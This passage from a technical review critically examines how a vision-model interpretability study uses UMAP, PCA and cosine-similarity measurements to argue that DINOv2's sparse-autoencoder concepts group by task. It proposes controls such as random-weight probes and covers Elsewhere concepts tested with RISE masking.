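| Minimum distance | How closely linked points can pack on the page | A small value gives dense clumps with white space between them; a large value gives a more even spread |
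| Metric | How to measure distance in the full space | Changes which points count as neighbours |
| Initialisation | Where the points start before step 4 moves them | Affects where separate groups end up relative to one another |

A common default for k is 15 neighbours, which links each of the 32,000 atoms directly to less than 0.05% of the dictionary. Minimum distance affects only the layout, because the links are fixed before it is applied. Whether distance is measured by cosine or in a straight line matters little for vectors of length 1, because the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so both metrics pick the same neighbours.

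Initialisation matters because groups with no links between them repel each other only weakly once they are apart, and the calculation does not then correct their relative positions. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) cites a study that found initialisation critical for preserving the global structure of data in both UMAP and t-SNE, an older method that works similarly.

Fel and colleagues don't report their UMAP settings or how many random seeds they tried, so readers can't tell whether a gap in the maps comes from the dictionary or from UMAP's minimum distance setting.

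### PCA as a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much simpler way to draw a map. It subtracts the mean from every vector and finds the direction u₁ along which the data vary most, then, among directions at right angles to u₁, the direction u₂ along which they vary most. It plots each mean-subtracted vector x at the point (x·u₁, x·u₂). PCA has no neighbourhood size to choose and no random start, so the same data always give the same map, apart from mirror images.

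PCA is a linear projection, so it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Two dots that are far apart on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the full space, but two dots that touch may be far apart in one of the 766 directions the map leaves out. UMAP can place distant points close together and nearby points far apart.

A linear projection turns straight lines into straight lines or points, so any curve in the map must come from a curve in the data. Fel and colleagues use this argument to show that the smooth shapes among the tokens of single images are not artifacts of the projection.

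PCA's weakness is that two directions may capture little of the variance. If the data varied equally in all 768 directions, a two-dimensional map would show 2/768 of the variance, about 0.3%. The usual safeguard is to print this share beside the plot.

### The map coloured by importance

The main map shows the same UMAP layout of the whole dictionary three times, coloured in turn by importance for classification, segmentation and depth. The concepts that score high for classification are spread widely across the layout, while those for segmentation and depth sit in smaller, more compact areas. Fel and colleagues suggest that these may be "functional regions".

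One strength of the maps is that UMAP placed the dots using only the atoms, with no information about the tasks. The dots with high segmentation scores form compact areas, which shows that atoms near each other tend to have similar scores. If the scores were unrelated to the geometry of the dictionary, these dots would be scattered at random.

However, some of this similarity follows from how the score works, because similar atoms align similarly with any given output. If two atoms have cosine similarity s, their alignments with an output differ by at most √(2 − 2s) times the length of that output's weight vector, which is 0.14 of the length at a similarity of 0.99 and 0.45 at 0.9. This bound also holds for a probe with random weights. Colouring the same layout with the scores of a few random probes would therefore show how much patchiness to expect from this effect alone, but the study does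 not include that comparison.

The size of the coloured areas is also hard to interpret. The classification probe has more outputs, which could by itself spread its colours further. The colours show relative magnitude within a task, so if a few concepts score far above the rest, the others will look faint and the area will look small. The apparent overlap between tasks is hard to interpret for the same reasons, so counting the concepts that two tasks share would be more informative than comparing colours. By chance, two sets of 500 concepts from a dictionary of 32,000 would share about eight.

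### "Visibly clustered" and "no strong modularity"

In the paper's ICLR version, Fel and colleagues describe the dictionary in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in the caption to the importance map that the groupings relevant to each task are "visibly clustered", but in the caption to another UMAP of the same atoms, coloured by Hoyer score, they report "no strong modularity" and call the concept space weakly clustered. In the revised version, they drop "no strong modularity" from that caption but still find "no clear modular organization" in a further UMAP, which adds lines between concepts that are often active together.

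High importance scores can cluster on the map even if the dictionary is not modular. Modularity concerns the positions of the dots, and a modular dictionary would form separate groups with empty space between them. Clustering in the importance map concerns the colours, and means that high scores occur near other high scores. Similarly, a city can have clearly expensive areas without any empty land separating them from the cheaper ones.

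The two captions describe a continuous cloud of concepts in which some parts matter more to segmentation or depth. This supports a weak version of claim (b), that a task's concepts lie near each other, but not a strong version, that each task has its own separate region. Because the cloud has no gaps, the boundary of the "segmentation region" depends on the importance score a researcher chooses as the cutoff.

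The lines between co-active concepts crisscross the whole map. This is not surprising, since each token is limited to about eight concepts and a second near-duplicate would add little. Concepts active in the same token might describe an animal, its fur and its place in the image, and there is no reason for those concepts to be close together.

### The top 500 concepts for each task

Fel and colleagues also drew a PCA map of the 500 highest-scoring concepts for each task (1.6% of the dictionary). As a control, they drew one of 500 random concepts.

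| Set of 500 | Appearance on the PCA map |
|---|---|
| Classification | Broadly scattered |
| Segmentation | A low-dimensional arc |
| Depth | Two groups |
| Random | No visible structure |

Fel and colleagues conclude that each task draws on a geometrically distinct subregion of the concept space. The plots only partly support this. The paper describes a separate projection for each set of concepts, so each plot has its own axes, and the position of a segmentation concept in one plot can't be compared with that of a depth concept in another. The plots show the shape of each set but not whether the sets occupy separate regions. Plotting all four sets on shared axes would help. The paper also doesn't report the share of variance that each plot captures, so the shapes could be either the main feature of a set or a small part of it.

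The concepts used for classification show no visible clustering in the plot. Fel and colleagues attribute this scatter to the range of features needed to recognise many classes, which is plausible.

The arc for segmentation is more interesting because PCA can't bend a straight line into a curve. But arcs are common when items form a gradual sequence and each resembles only those near it. The arc is therefore evidence that the segmentation concepts vary along roughly one dimension, although Fel and colleagues don't identify what changes along it.

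Fel and colleagues suggest that the two depth groups could reflect the different families of depth cues they found (covered in a later section), but there are three families and only two groups in the plot. One group might instead raise the scores of near depth bins and the other those of far bins. Colouring each dot by the depth bin it supports most would distinguish the two explanations.

The random set is a fair control for PCA, because it shows that PCA doesn't produce arcs or groups from just any 500 atoms of this dictionary. But it doesn't control for the score's bias towards similar atoms, so the top 500 atoms for a probe with random weights might also show some structure.

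### What a UMAP layout can't show

The distance between two groups on a UMAP means little. Step 4 pushes unlinked points apart whether their cosine similarity is 0.2 or −0.5, because the weight is zero in both cases. If the segmentation and depth areas are on opposite sides of the map, that is not evidence that the two tasks use very different concepts.

The size and density of a group are equally unreliable. McInnes and colleagues deliberately remove differences in density by giving every point its own distance scale, so that the data look evenly spread. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes a variant, DensMAP, that tries to restore these differences.

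As a result, the area of a group on an ordinary UMAP depends more on how many atoms it contains than on how much of the representation space it covers. The number of atoms depends partly on the sparse autoencoder, which Fel and colleagues suggest may use more atoms for directions in which the activations vary a lot, because errors there increase its loss most. A task could therefore look widespread because its concepts fall in a part of the space that the autoencoder divided finely.

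Pairs of opposite vectors, such as the atoms for white and black shirts, are a problem for these maps. The two atoms in a pair lie on the same axis, so a probe can use both through one direction of its weights. But their cosine similarity is −1, which gives the greatest possible cosine distance, so UMAP never links them and can put them anywhere on the map. Fel and colleagues warn that analyses based on cosine similarity may treat these pairs as unrelated features. If a task relies on both ends of an axis, its concepts will form two areas on the map even though they involve one direction.

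Using 1 − |cosine similarity| as the distance would make opposite atoms neighbours. PCA shows opposite atoms better because it places them symmetrically on either side of the zero vector's position on the map.

### How badly maps go wrong

UMAP can also fail to keep neighbours together, which is its main purpose. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an explorer for sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a language model, with about 65,000 features for each of its 26 layers. The paper reports two features for "music album" that were nearest neighbours in the full space but that UMAP separated.

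Their explorer therefore includes a second method, ball mapper, which works in the full space. It covers the points with balls of a fixed radius, draws each ball as a node and connects two nodes if their balls share a point. The music album features fell into the same ball. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters of features for everyday objects, while ball mapper showed several smaller ones.

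These are selected examples from one language model, and Yan and colleagues don't report how often UMAP separated true neighbours. Ball mapper's groupings also depend on its settings. By default, the explorer shrinks the balls until no node holds more than five features. Smaller balls overlap less, so some of the extra clusters may come from that limit.

*EmbedOR* (2025) reports the same kind of error on 25,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). UMAP placed some pairs of images far apart even though they were close in the original data. The paper measures closeness with the distance measure from its own competing method, which favours that method, but the comparison still shows that UMAP can separate pairs that another reasonable measure puts close together.

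The strongest theoretical results concern t-SNE, which also converts distances to neighbours into weights and searches for a layout with matching weights. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measured clustering with the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 when clusters are well separated and near 0 when there is almost no separation. They proved that for any dataset with clusters, another dataset has exactly the same t-SNE maps but a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero.

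The proof works because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's weights unchanged. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, so the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, gives distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The score drops to about 0.015, yet t-SNE draws the same map. Bergam and colleagues altered a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each in this way, and the maps of the real and altered data were hard to tell apart.

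UMAP has a similar blind spot, as concepts A and B showed, because it subtracts each point's smallest distance before it calculates the weights.

Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE is unstable when all the points are nearly the same distance apart. They took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than 1%, and got very different maps. The atoms of a concept dictionary are also nearly equidistant if they have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal. In the most evenly spread dictionary of 32,000 atoms that Fel and colleagues could compute, no cosine similarity exceeds 0.066, so every squared distance is within 7% of 2. A dictionary that fitted the Linear Representation Hypothesis perfectly would therefore suit t-SNE poorly, and clusters on its map could come from tiny differences in distance. However, Bergam and colleagues chose their 1% changes deliberately, so ordinary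 noise may change the maps less.

t-SNE has trouble with outliers as well. It can't draw one point far from all the others, and in practice distant outliers often end up inside a cluster. An unusual concept could look like an ordinary member of a group.

### The case for using them

t-SNE does have some theoretical support. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and by Arora and colleagues (2018) that it separates clusters in the map if they are well enough separated in the data. But Yang and colleagues (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, and those datasets didn't meet the conditions for this guarantee.

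The altered datasets also support a modest defence of the map. They keep the order of every point's neighbours and change only how much nearer one neighbour is than another, so the map can be right about which concepts are neighbours even when it exaggerates how close they are. The weak version of claim (b) depends on this order.

The case for reading large-scale structure from a map is weaker. McInnes and colleagues write that UMAP "arguably" preserves more global structure than t-SNE, and *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) repeats the claim without the qualifier. The finding about initialisation suggests that much of this advantage depends on where the points start. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter (2023) found that both methods often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters in single-cell data. Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof that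 any method mapping data to a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbours for almost all datasets.

Fel and colleagues note that UMAP preserves only local geometry, and they advise users of DinoVision, the interactive map released with the study, to be careful with its global clusters. DinoVision is a good use of UMAP because mistakes do little harm there. Users can click on a dot to see where the concept fires in images, so they can tell if a neighbouring dot is unrelated. The tool helped Fel and colleagues discover the register-only concepts.

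### Checking a map

A researcher who wants to use a map as evidence can start by redrawing it with different random seeds, numbers of neighbours, minimum distances and starting positions. A group that appears with only one combination of settings is probably an artefact. A group that appears in every run may still be an artefact, because every run uses the same kind of link weights.

The next check measures how well the map preserves neighbours. The simplest score is the share of each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the full space that are still among its 15 nearest on the map. A random layout of 32,000 points would keep about 0.05% of them, so even a poor map will easily beat chance. It is more useful to compare the score with those of other maps of the same data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) cites ZADU, a Python library for measuring the reliability of such maps.

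An average can hide a badly distorted region, so it helps to score each point separately. *FADEx* (2026) gives each point a distortion score that is close to 1 where distortion is low, below 1 where the map shrinks the neighbourhood and above 1 where it expands it. The true neighbours of one high-distortion point were scattered across the map, while those of a low-distortion point stayed together. On UMAP layouts, the score correlated with a standard measure, the ratio of average local distances on the map to those in the data, at 0.7 to 1.0 on five datasets and moderately on two. Colouring the DINOv2 map by such a score would show whether the compact segmentation and depth areas are in its reliable parts.

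Any grouping on a two-dimensional map needs to be confirmed in the full space. A researcher could find the 15 nearest neighbours of each of the top 500 segmentation concepts, using all 768 dimensions, and count how many are also in the top 500. If the concepts were scattered at random, the share would be about 1.6%, or one neighbour for every four concepts. Repeating the count for probes with random weights would show how much of any excess over 1.6% comes from the way the score selects concepts. Fel and colleagues checked the full space differently, by comparing the cosine similarities and spectra of each task's top 100 concepts with those of random sets.

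## Similarity and spread measured in the full space

Two-dimensional maps can distort distances, so they can't settle whether a task's concepts lie together. Fel and colleagues therefore also worked with all 768 dimensions of each atom. They measured how much of the dictionary each task uses, how similar a task's 100 highest-scoring concepts are to one another, and how many directions those 100 concepts cover. They also compared the whole dictionary with two artificial ones of the same size. These measurements mean little without a suitable baseline.

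### How much of the dictionary each task uses

Fel and colleagues plotted histograms of concept importance scores for each task. Ranked by how much of the dictionary they use, classification comes first and depth last. The text gives no counts and no cutoff above which a concept counts as used, so the histograms show the order of the tasks but not the size of the gaps between them.

A rough calculation can test their proposal that the rank of the probes explains this. If an atom points in a random direction and the probe's weights span r of the 768 dimensions, the part of the atom that the probe can detect has a length of about √(r/768). The table gives this length for each probe's maximum possible rank.

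| Task | Outputs | Highest possible rank | Detectable part of a random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1,000 classes | 768 | 100% of its length |
| Segmentation | 150 classes | 150 | 44% |
| Depth | 256 bins | 256 | 58% |

These figures imply that depth should use more of the dictionary than segmentation, but the study found the reverse. Rank could still explain the result if the depth probe's real rank is far below 256. This is likely, because neighbouring bins need similar weights. If the weights of all 256 bins varied along only three directions, the probe would detect about 6% of a random atom's length. Measuring the rank of the trained weights would test this, but Fel and colleagues don't report it.

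A better comparison would give the tasks the same number of outputs. For example, a researcher could merge the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 150 broader ones, train a new classifier and measure its breadth as

N = (Σ|φᵢ|)² / Σφᵢ²,

where φᵢ is the importance of concept i. N equals n when n concepts have equal scores and all the others score zero, and it doesn't change if all the weights double. If the new classifier's N were close to segmentation's, the difference in breadth would come from the probes and tell us little about DINOv2.

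### How much the tasks overlap

Fel and colleagues describe the overlap between the tasks' concepts as minimal, or weak in the conference version, but neither version gives a number. If each task's top 100 concepts were chosen at random, two tasks would share only about 0.3 concepts on average, and about 73% of pairs would share none. A small overlap is therefore consistent with claim (a), that tasks use different concepts, but would also occur without any organised division of labour. A large overlap would be strong evidence against the claim.

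The breadth result makes a small overlap harder to interpret. If classification uses a large share of the dictionary, many of the concepts that segmentation uses probably fall within that share. The two tasks could have no top-100 concepts in common and still share most of the concepts that affect their outputs.

Counting shared atoms also misses near-duplicates. Two tasks may depend on nearly the same direction through different atoms, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the count would still be zero. Comparing pairs made of one atom from each task would be more informative. If each task has its own region, as the strong version of claim (b) holds, these pairs should be less similar than pairs within a task. The study's histograms can't test this because they contain only within-task pairs and a baseline from the whole dictionary.

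### The dictionary against two artificial ones

The dictionary's 32,000 atoms form about 512 million pairs. The largest absolute cosine similarity among these pairs is the dictionary's maximum coherence, which the Linear Representation Hypothesis requires to be small.

Fel and colleagues built two baselines. For the random baseline, they drew each atom's 768 numbers from a normal distribution and rescaled the atom to length 1, so the atoms resemble an autoencoder's before training. The second baseline approximates a Grassmannian frame, an arrangement of vectors with the lowest possible maximum coherence. No formula gives the best arrangement at this size, so they adapted an existing search algorithm to run on a graphics processor, where each run takes six hours. This produced the evenly spread dictionary mentioned earlier, which has a maximum coherence of 0.066.

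No arrangement of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions can have a maximum coherence below about 0.036, which is also the typical size of the cosine similarity between random vectors, 1/√768. The average pair in a Grassmannian frame therefore can't be much closer to a right angle than a random pair. The frame lowers the largest similarities instead. Across 512 million random pairs, the largest cosine similarity would be about 0.21, roughly three times the value for the computed frame.

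The DINOv2 dictionary differs from the random baseline in the opposite direction. Its similarities have a flatter central peak and heavier tails, so more pairs are strongly alike or strongly opposed. Fel and colleagues describe most atoms as weakly correlated, with a "non-negligible fraction" in tight clusters, but don't quantify that fraction. Their plot shows density on a logarithmic scale with marks down to 10⁻⁶, which makes rare pairs easy to see. At that density, a similarity interval 0.01 wide holds only about five of the 512 million pairs.

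They also compared singular values, which measure how evenly the atoms spread over directions. The square of a singular value is the total squared length of the atoms along one of 768 perpendicular directions, and the squares add up to 32,000. If the atoms were evenly spread, every singular value would be about 6.5, and for random atoms they would range from about 5.5 to 7.5. The singular values of the DINOv2 dictionary fall much more steeply, so its atoms are concentrated along some directions and have little length along others.

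The text gives no values for this curve, but the plot's vertical axis is marked up to 20. If the plot isn't cropped, the largest singular value is probably below 25, and the most crowded direction would hold less than 2% of the total. The stable rank (the total divided by the largest squared singular value) would then be above 50, compared with 5.9 in the 2,000-atom test of the same type of autoencoder. The large dictionary therefore seems much less crowded than the small one, although it is still more crowded than chance.

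One plausible reason for the crowding is that the autoencoder tends to place more atoms where the activations vary most. Fel and colleagues also speculate that the model's last normalisation step stretches the activations along some directions. Neither explanation involves the downstream tasks.

The convex-hull rule, which was associated with more crowded atoms in the 2,000-atom test, probably contributes to the crowding too. Random vectors and Grassmannian frames don't follow this rule. A closer baseline would be 32,000 of the 128,000 centroids, chosen at random and rescaled to length 1. If these were just as crowded as the atoms, the dictionary's geometry would mostly reflect the activations rather than what the autoencoder learned.

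### Opposite pairs

The dictionary has a few opposite pairs, like the white and black shirts. The conference version also shows pairs for vertical and horizontal lines, and for a person on the left and on the right. Fel and colleagues interpret each pair as the two ends of one axis, where the sign determines the meaning.

Pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions violate the near-orthogonality condition as badly as possible, because the condition ignores sign. In practice they cause little interference. A token with 3 units of the white-shirt atom gives a reading of about −3 on the black-shirt atom, and an encoder that sets negative readings to zero discards it. Interference is a problem only in tokens that contain both concepts, because the two cancel out.

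The autoencoder's design also encourages these pairs. Its codes can't be negative, so if tokens vary in both directions along an axis, the dictionary needs an atom at each end. An autoencoder that allowed negative codes could cover the axis with one atom. The pairs are therefore good evidence that activations spread both ways along some meaningful axes, but weaker evidence that DINOv2 represents the two ends as separate concepts.

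Opposite pairs can also make average cosine similarity a misleading summary of a group of atoms. If a group has 50 copies of one vector and 50 copies of its opposite, all 100 atoms lie on a single line, yet their average cosine similarity is about −0.01, close to the average for random atoms. Absolute similarities or a spectrum would reveal the line.

### Concepts that fire together

The crowding might also arise because concepts that are active in the same tokens come to point in similar directions. Fel and colleagues tested this by comparing the co-activation of pairs of concepts (ZᵀZ) with their cosine similarity (DDᵀ). Co-activation is the product of the two concepts' activations in each token, summed over all tokens. The correlation between the two measures is r = 0.28, so a linear prediction from co-activation accounts for 8% of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.08).

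Even this weak correlation may reveal little about DINOv2. Fel and colleagues note in a footnote that multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the products gives approximately the total squared length of the tokens, which can't be negative. They conclude that a positive correlation may be inherent to methods that rebuild activations as weighted sums.

That guarantee doesn't cover pairs of different concepts on their own, because the sum also includes each concept paired with itself. For example, a token made of one unit each of two atoms with a cosine similarity of −0.5 has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1. The total is positive, although the two different concepts contribute −1. The correlation among different concepts could therefore have been negative, so a value of 0.28 is a real finding if the calculation left out the self-pairs. Fel and colleagues don't state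 whether it did.

The correlation may also depend heavily on a few unusual concepts. Three concepts, which encode whether a token is at the left, right or bottom of the image, are active across the whole dataset and so co-occur with almost every other concept. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to them.

Fel and colleagues also looked for groups in the co-activation table and concluded that concepts co-activate without forming clear clusters. The table's eigenvalues fall smoothly, whereas separate groups of concepts that fire together would produce some large eigenvalues followed by a sudden drop. The eigenvalues fall less steeply than those of a random table with the same sparsity, and more steeply than those of a table with the real off-diagonal values shuffled.

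This is limited evidence about whether tasks use separate concepts. A photograph of a rabbit on grass contains an object to classify, an outline to trace and distances to estimate, so even if each task had its own concepts, concepts for different tasks would often be active in the same tokens.

### Similarity within a task's top 100

Fel and colleagues found that, for all three tasks, the 4,950 pairs formed by a task's 100 most important concepts are significantly more similar than pairs from the whole dictionary. They report no average similarities in the text, but the similarity axis of the plot in the conference version is marked from −0.4 to 0.8. The baseline is labelled as all pairs in the dictionary in the plot's legend but as random subsets in its caption. The difference hardly matters, because pairs from a random subset are on average as similar as all pairs.

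The histogram for depth has two peaks, which suggests that the depth concepts fall into two groups. Two groups of 50 would give 2,450 pairs within groups and 2,500 between them, so the two peaks would be about equal in size.

The eigenvalue spectrum measures how many directions the 100 atoms cover. If D_T is the matrix with these atoms as its rows, each eigenvalue of D_TᵀD_T is the sum of the atoms' squared projections onto one of a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to 100, so dividing by 100 turns them into shares. Each of 100 directions would hold 1% if the atoms were all at right angles to one another, and one direction would hold 100% if they were identical apart from their signs.

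The spectra for all three tasks fall much faster than those for random subsets, most steeply for segmentation and depth. The plot covers about the first 50 directions on a logarithmic scale marked at 0.01 and 0.1, and the text again gives no values. Fel and colleagues conclude that each task activates a "low-dimensional functional subspace", a small set of directions devoted to that task.

### Similarity that comes from selection

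At least part of this result has a simpler explanation, which comes from a calculation based on the definition of the importance score and isn't in the study.

A concept reaches a task's top 100 partly because its atom aligns with the probe's weights, and atoms that align with the same direction must resemble each other. Suppose a probe has one output, with weights along a unit vector w, and each of the 100 selected atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w. Each atom can then be written as

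Dᵢ = 0.5w + √0.75 rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a unit vector at right angles to w. The cosine similarity of two selected atoms is

Dᵢ·Dⱼ = 0.25 + 0.75(rᵢ·rⱼ).

If the atoms share only their alignment with w, the last term averages zero and the pairs' average similarity is 0.25. Random pairs would average zero and rarely fall outside ±0.1, so the two histograms would barely overlap.

Selection also makes the spectrum steeper. The largest eigenvalue is about 1 + 99 × 0.25 = 25.75, so one direction accounts for about 26% of the sum of the eigenvalues, compared with about 2% for 100 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The effective number of directions, calculated by applying the formula for N to the eigenvalues, drops from about 89 to about 14. The set would look low-dimensional even though its atoms share only the direction the researcher used to select them.

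Real probes have many outputs, and the top 100 atoms may align with different outputs. The table assumes that the outputs' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and that each atom has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one of these vectors.

| How the 100 atoms divide among outputs | Average similarity of pairs | Share held by the largest direction |
|---|---|---|
| All with one output | 0.25 | 26% |
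| 50 with each of two outputs | 0.12 | 13% |
| 10 with each of ten outputs | 0.02 | 3% |
| Random atoms | 0 | 2% |

Selection would therefore produce the weakest clustering in classification, the task with the most independent outputs. That matches the study, where the spectra of segmentation and depth fall fastest. Selection would also produce two peaks for depth if some atoms supported near bins and others far bins, with weights pointing in opposite directions. Pairs within each group would have similarities around 0.25, and pairs between the groups around −0.25.

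However, the argument depends on a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the probe, which is high. In a dictionary of 32,000 random atoms, the 100 best aligned with a given direction would have an average cosine similarity of only 0.11 with that direction. The average cosine similarity between pairs of these atoms would then be 0.012, too small to see on a histogram. Selection has a visible effect only if the dictionary is already crowded. The next table shows how crowded it has to be, assuming that the atoms are spread evenly over some number of dimensions and that the probe's direction is random.

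| Dimensions that the atoms occupy | Average similarity among the 100 best-aligned atoms |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.65 |

The DINOv2 dictionary is crowded, but the scale of the singular-value plot suggests that it covers more than 50 dimensions, so a random probe might select atoms that are anywhere from slightly to moderately similar. The importance score also includes each concept's mean activation, so some poorly aligned but very active concepts enter the top 100, which weakens the effect of selection. Selection probably accounts for some of the similarity that Fel and colleagues measured, but their data don't show how much.

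As with the maps, the control needs to be a meaningless probe, not a random subset of atoms. Applying the same random rotation to all of a probe's weights would point it in arbitrary directions while keeping its rank and the relations between its outputs, such as the similarity of neighbouring depth bins. Another option is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which would keep the training procedure the same. If the real probe's top 100 atoms were clearly more similar than the controls' top 100, claim (b) would have much better support.

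Subtracting the average of the 100 atoms before computing the spectrum would remove most of what the atoms share through a single output. If the spectrum stayed steep, that would point to additional structure. The PCA maps of the top 500 concepts do subtract the average, and the segmentation concepts still form an arc on them. One shared direction wouldn't produce an arc, so selection by a single output is unlikely to explain everything about segmentation.

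The similarities count against the strict Linear Representation Hypothesis, whatever their cause. A probe can find 100 very similar atoms only if the dictionary contains them, so the dictionary must have crowded areas that the probes read from. The similarities don't establish whether DINOv2 reserves those areas for particular tasks.

### Controls in work on language models

A similar dispute arose earlier in research on language models. Park and colleagues reported that Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, represents hierarchical concepts such as animal and mammal in an orthogonal arrangement, and that categories form simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their equivalents in more dimensions). Before measuring, they whitened the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

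In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should have no such structure. One set had five invented categories of around 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These were also orthogonal and formed simplices. So did the animal categories when the researchers replaced the model's vectors with random, untrained ones. In another test, words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although the two should have pointed in opposite directions.

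Their explanation is that high-dimensional spaces produce these patterns by default. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal, whitening pushes them closer to right angles, and a random point almost never falls inside the simplex formed by a few others.

This explanation doesn't apply to DINOv2, because having many dimensions makes atoms less similar, and DINOv2's atoms were found to be more similar. A reader's comment under the post offers a closer parallel. The commenter points out that Park and colleagues included the mammal words when they calculated the animal direction, so those words would fall on its positive side anyway. The commenter sees the same problem with the invented categories, and doubts that either experiment could have turned out differently. The DINOv2 measurements are similarly circular, since the probe's weights select the atoms, which then turn out to share a direction.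 The comments include no reply from Park and colleagues.

Controls can also test the dictionary itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The DINOv2 dictionary's 88% reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that its atoms are the concepts the model uses.

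Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The restricted versions did almost as well.

| Test | Random baselines | Trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

None of these tests measures the geometry of a task's concepts, but the same kind of baseline would be useful for DINOv2. A researcher could replace the dictionary with random atoms, refit the codes and recompute the top 100 atoms for each of the three tasks. The calculation above predicts that these atoms would be barely more similar than chance, even with the real probes. If so, the similarity in the study comes from the learned dictionary, and the rotated probes would show how much of it is related to the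 tasks.

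## What the highest-scoring concepts respond to

Cosine similarities don't show what a task's concepts represent, so Fel and colleagues looked at the images in which the highest-scoring concepts are active. They found a different kind of concept for each task. In classification, some of the top concepts are active around an object instead of on it. In segmentation, the top concepts follow outlines, and in depth estimation they respond to cues such as perspective lines and shadows. These findings make claim (a), that tasks use different concepts, more concrete, but the evidence is stronger for some kinds of concept than for others.

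### Where a concept fires and what makes it fire

Every patch token has its own code, so a concept has one activation for each of the 256 patches in an image. An activation heat map draws these activations as colours over the image to show where the concept fires. A researcher can guess the concept's meaning from the pattern. For example, a concept that fires on the ears of many animals looks like an ear concept.

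A researcher can also test what the concept depends on by hiding, blurring or distorting part of the image, running it through the model again and measuring how the activation changes.

The two methods can disagree because attention can make a concept activate on a patch of grass in response to a rabbit on the other side of the image.

| Concepts | Where they fire | Tests with altered images |
|---|---|---|
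| Elsewhere concepts (classification) | Around the object | Random masking of parts of the image |
| Border concepts (segmentation) | Along outlines | None reported |
| Depth-cue concepts (depth) | Varies with the cue | Five manipulations |
| Register-only concepts | On tokens with no place in the image | None reported |
| Position concepts | At the left, right or bottom of every image | None reported |

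### Elsewhere concepts in classification

In their blog post, Fel and colleagues report that two concepts tend to dominate the ranking for each ImageNet class. For the rabbit class, one fires on the rabbit and the other fires nearly everywhere except on the rabbit. They call the second kind "Elsewhere" concepts, a name suggested by the interpretability researcher David Bau. In each of their examples (rabbits, foxes and cats), the Elsewhere concept is among the three most important for the class.

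An ordinary background concept would also fire on the grass around a rabbit, but an Elsewhere concept stops firing if someone removes only the rabbit.

Fel and colleagues write that the pattern appears across a wide range of classes and call it a fundamental strategy of vision transformers. But they illustrate only three classes, all animals, and don't report how many of the other 997 show it. They also study only one model.

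The importance score helps to explain why these concepts rank so high. If a rabbit covers a fifth of the patches, a concept that fires on the rabbit with strength 5 has a mean activation of 1 over all the patches. An Elsewhere concept that fires on the other four-fifths reaches the same mean with a strength of only 1.25. Averaging suits the score because the classifier also averages the patch tokens, but it means that a concept can rank near the top for a class without activating strongly on any single token.

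### How masking identifies the cause

To test what makes an Elsewhere concept fire, Fel and colleagues used RISE, the method of random multipliers described earlier, on the pixels of the image:

Γᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ].

Here x is the image, m is a random mask that hides parts of it, and f is the concept's activation after the masked image passes through the model and the sparse autoencoder. The score of location i is the average activation over all the masks that leave i visible. Each explanation took 8,000 passes through the model.

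To see what the scores can distinguish, suppose an image has four equal-sized regions (rabbit, grass, trees and sky) and each mask shows each region with probability one half.

| Hypothetical concept | Activation | Score of the rabbit | Score of the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background detector | Number of visible background regions | 1.5 | 2 |
| Elsewhere concept | The same number, but 0 if the rabbit is hidden | 1.5 | 1 |
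| Rabbit detector | 1 if the rabbit is visible, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The background detector and the Elsewhere concept activate on the same patches of the unmasked photograph, so their heat maps look identical. RISE separates them, because the grass scores highest for the background detector and the rabbit for the Elsewhere concept. But RISE alone doesn't distinguish an Elsewhere concept from a rabbit detector, so both the heat maps and RISE are necessary.

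In the study's examples, the animal was consistently the region that mattered most. Random error is unlikely to explain this. If each mask hides about half the image, each location's score averages about 4,000 runs, so its standard error is about 1.6% of the activation's standard deviation.

The test has three limitations. Photographs with large holes are unlike anything in DINOv2's training data, so the model may process them unusually. Fel and colleagues also don't explain how they turn a concept's activations on many tokens into the single number the formula requires. Finally, RISE finds the important pixels but doesn't show which of their properties matter. Pasting a fox over the rabbit would show whether the concept depends on rabbits in particular or on any prominent object.

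### Learned negation or spread-out evidence

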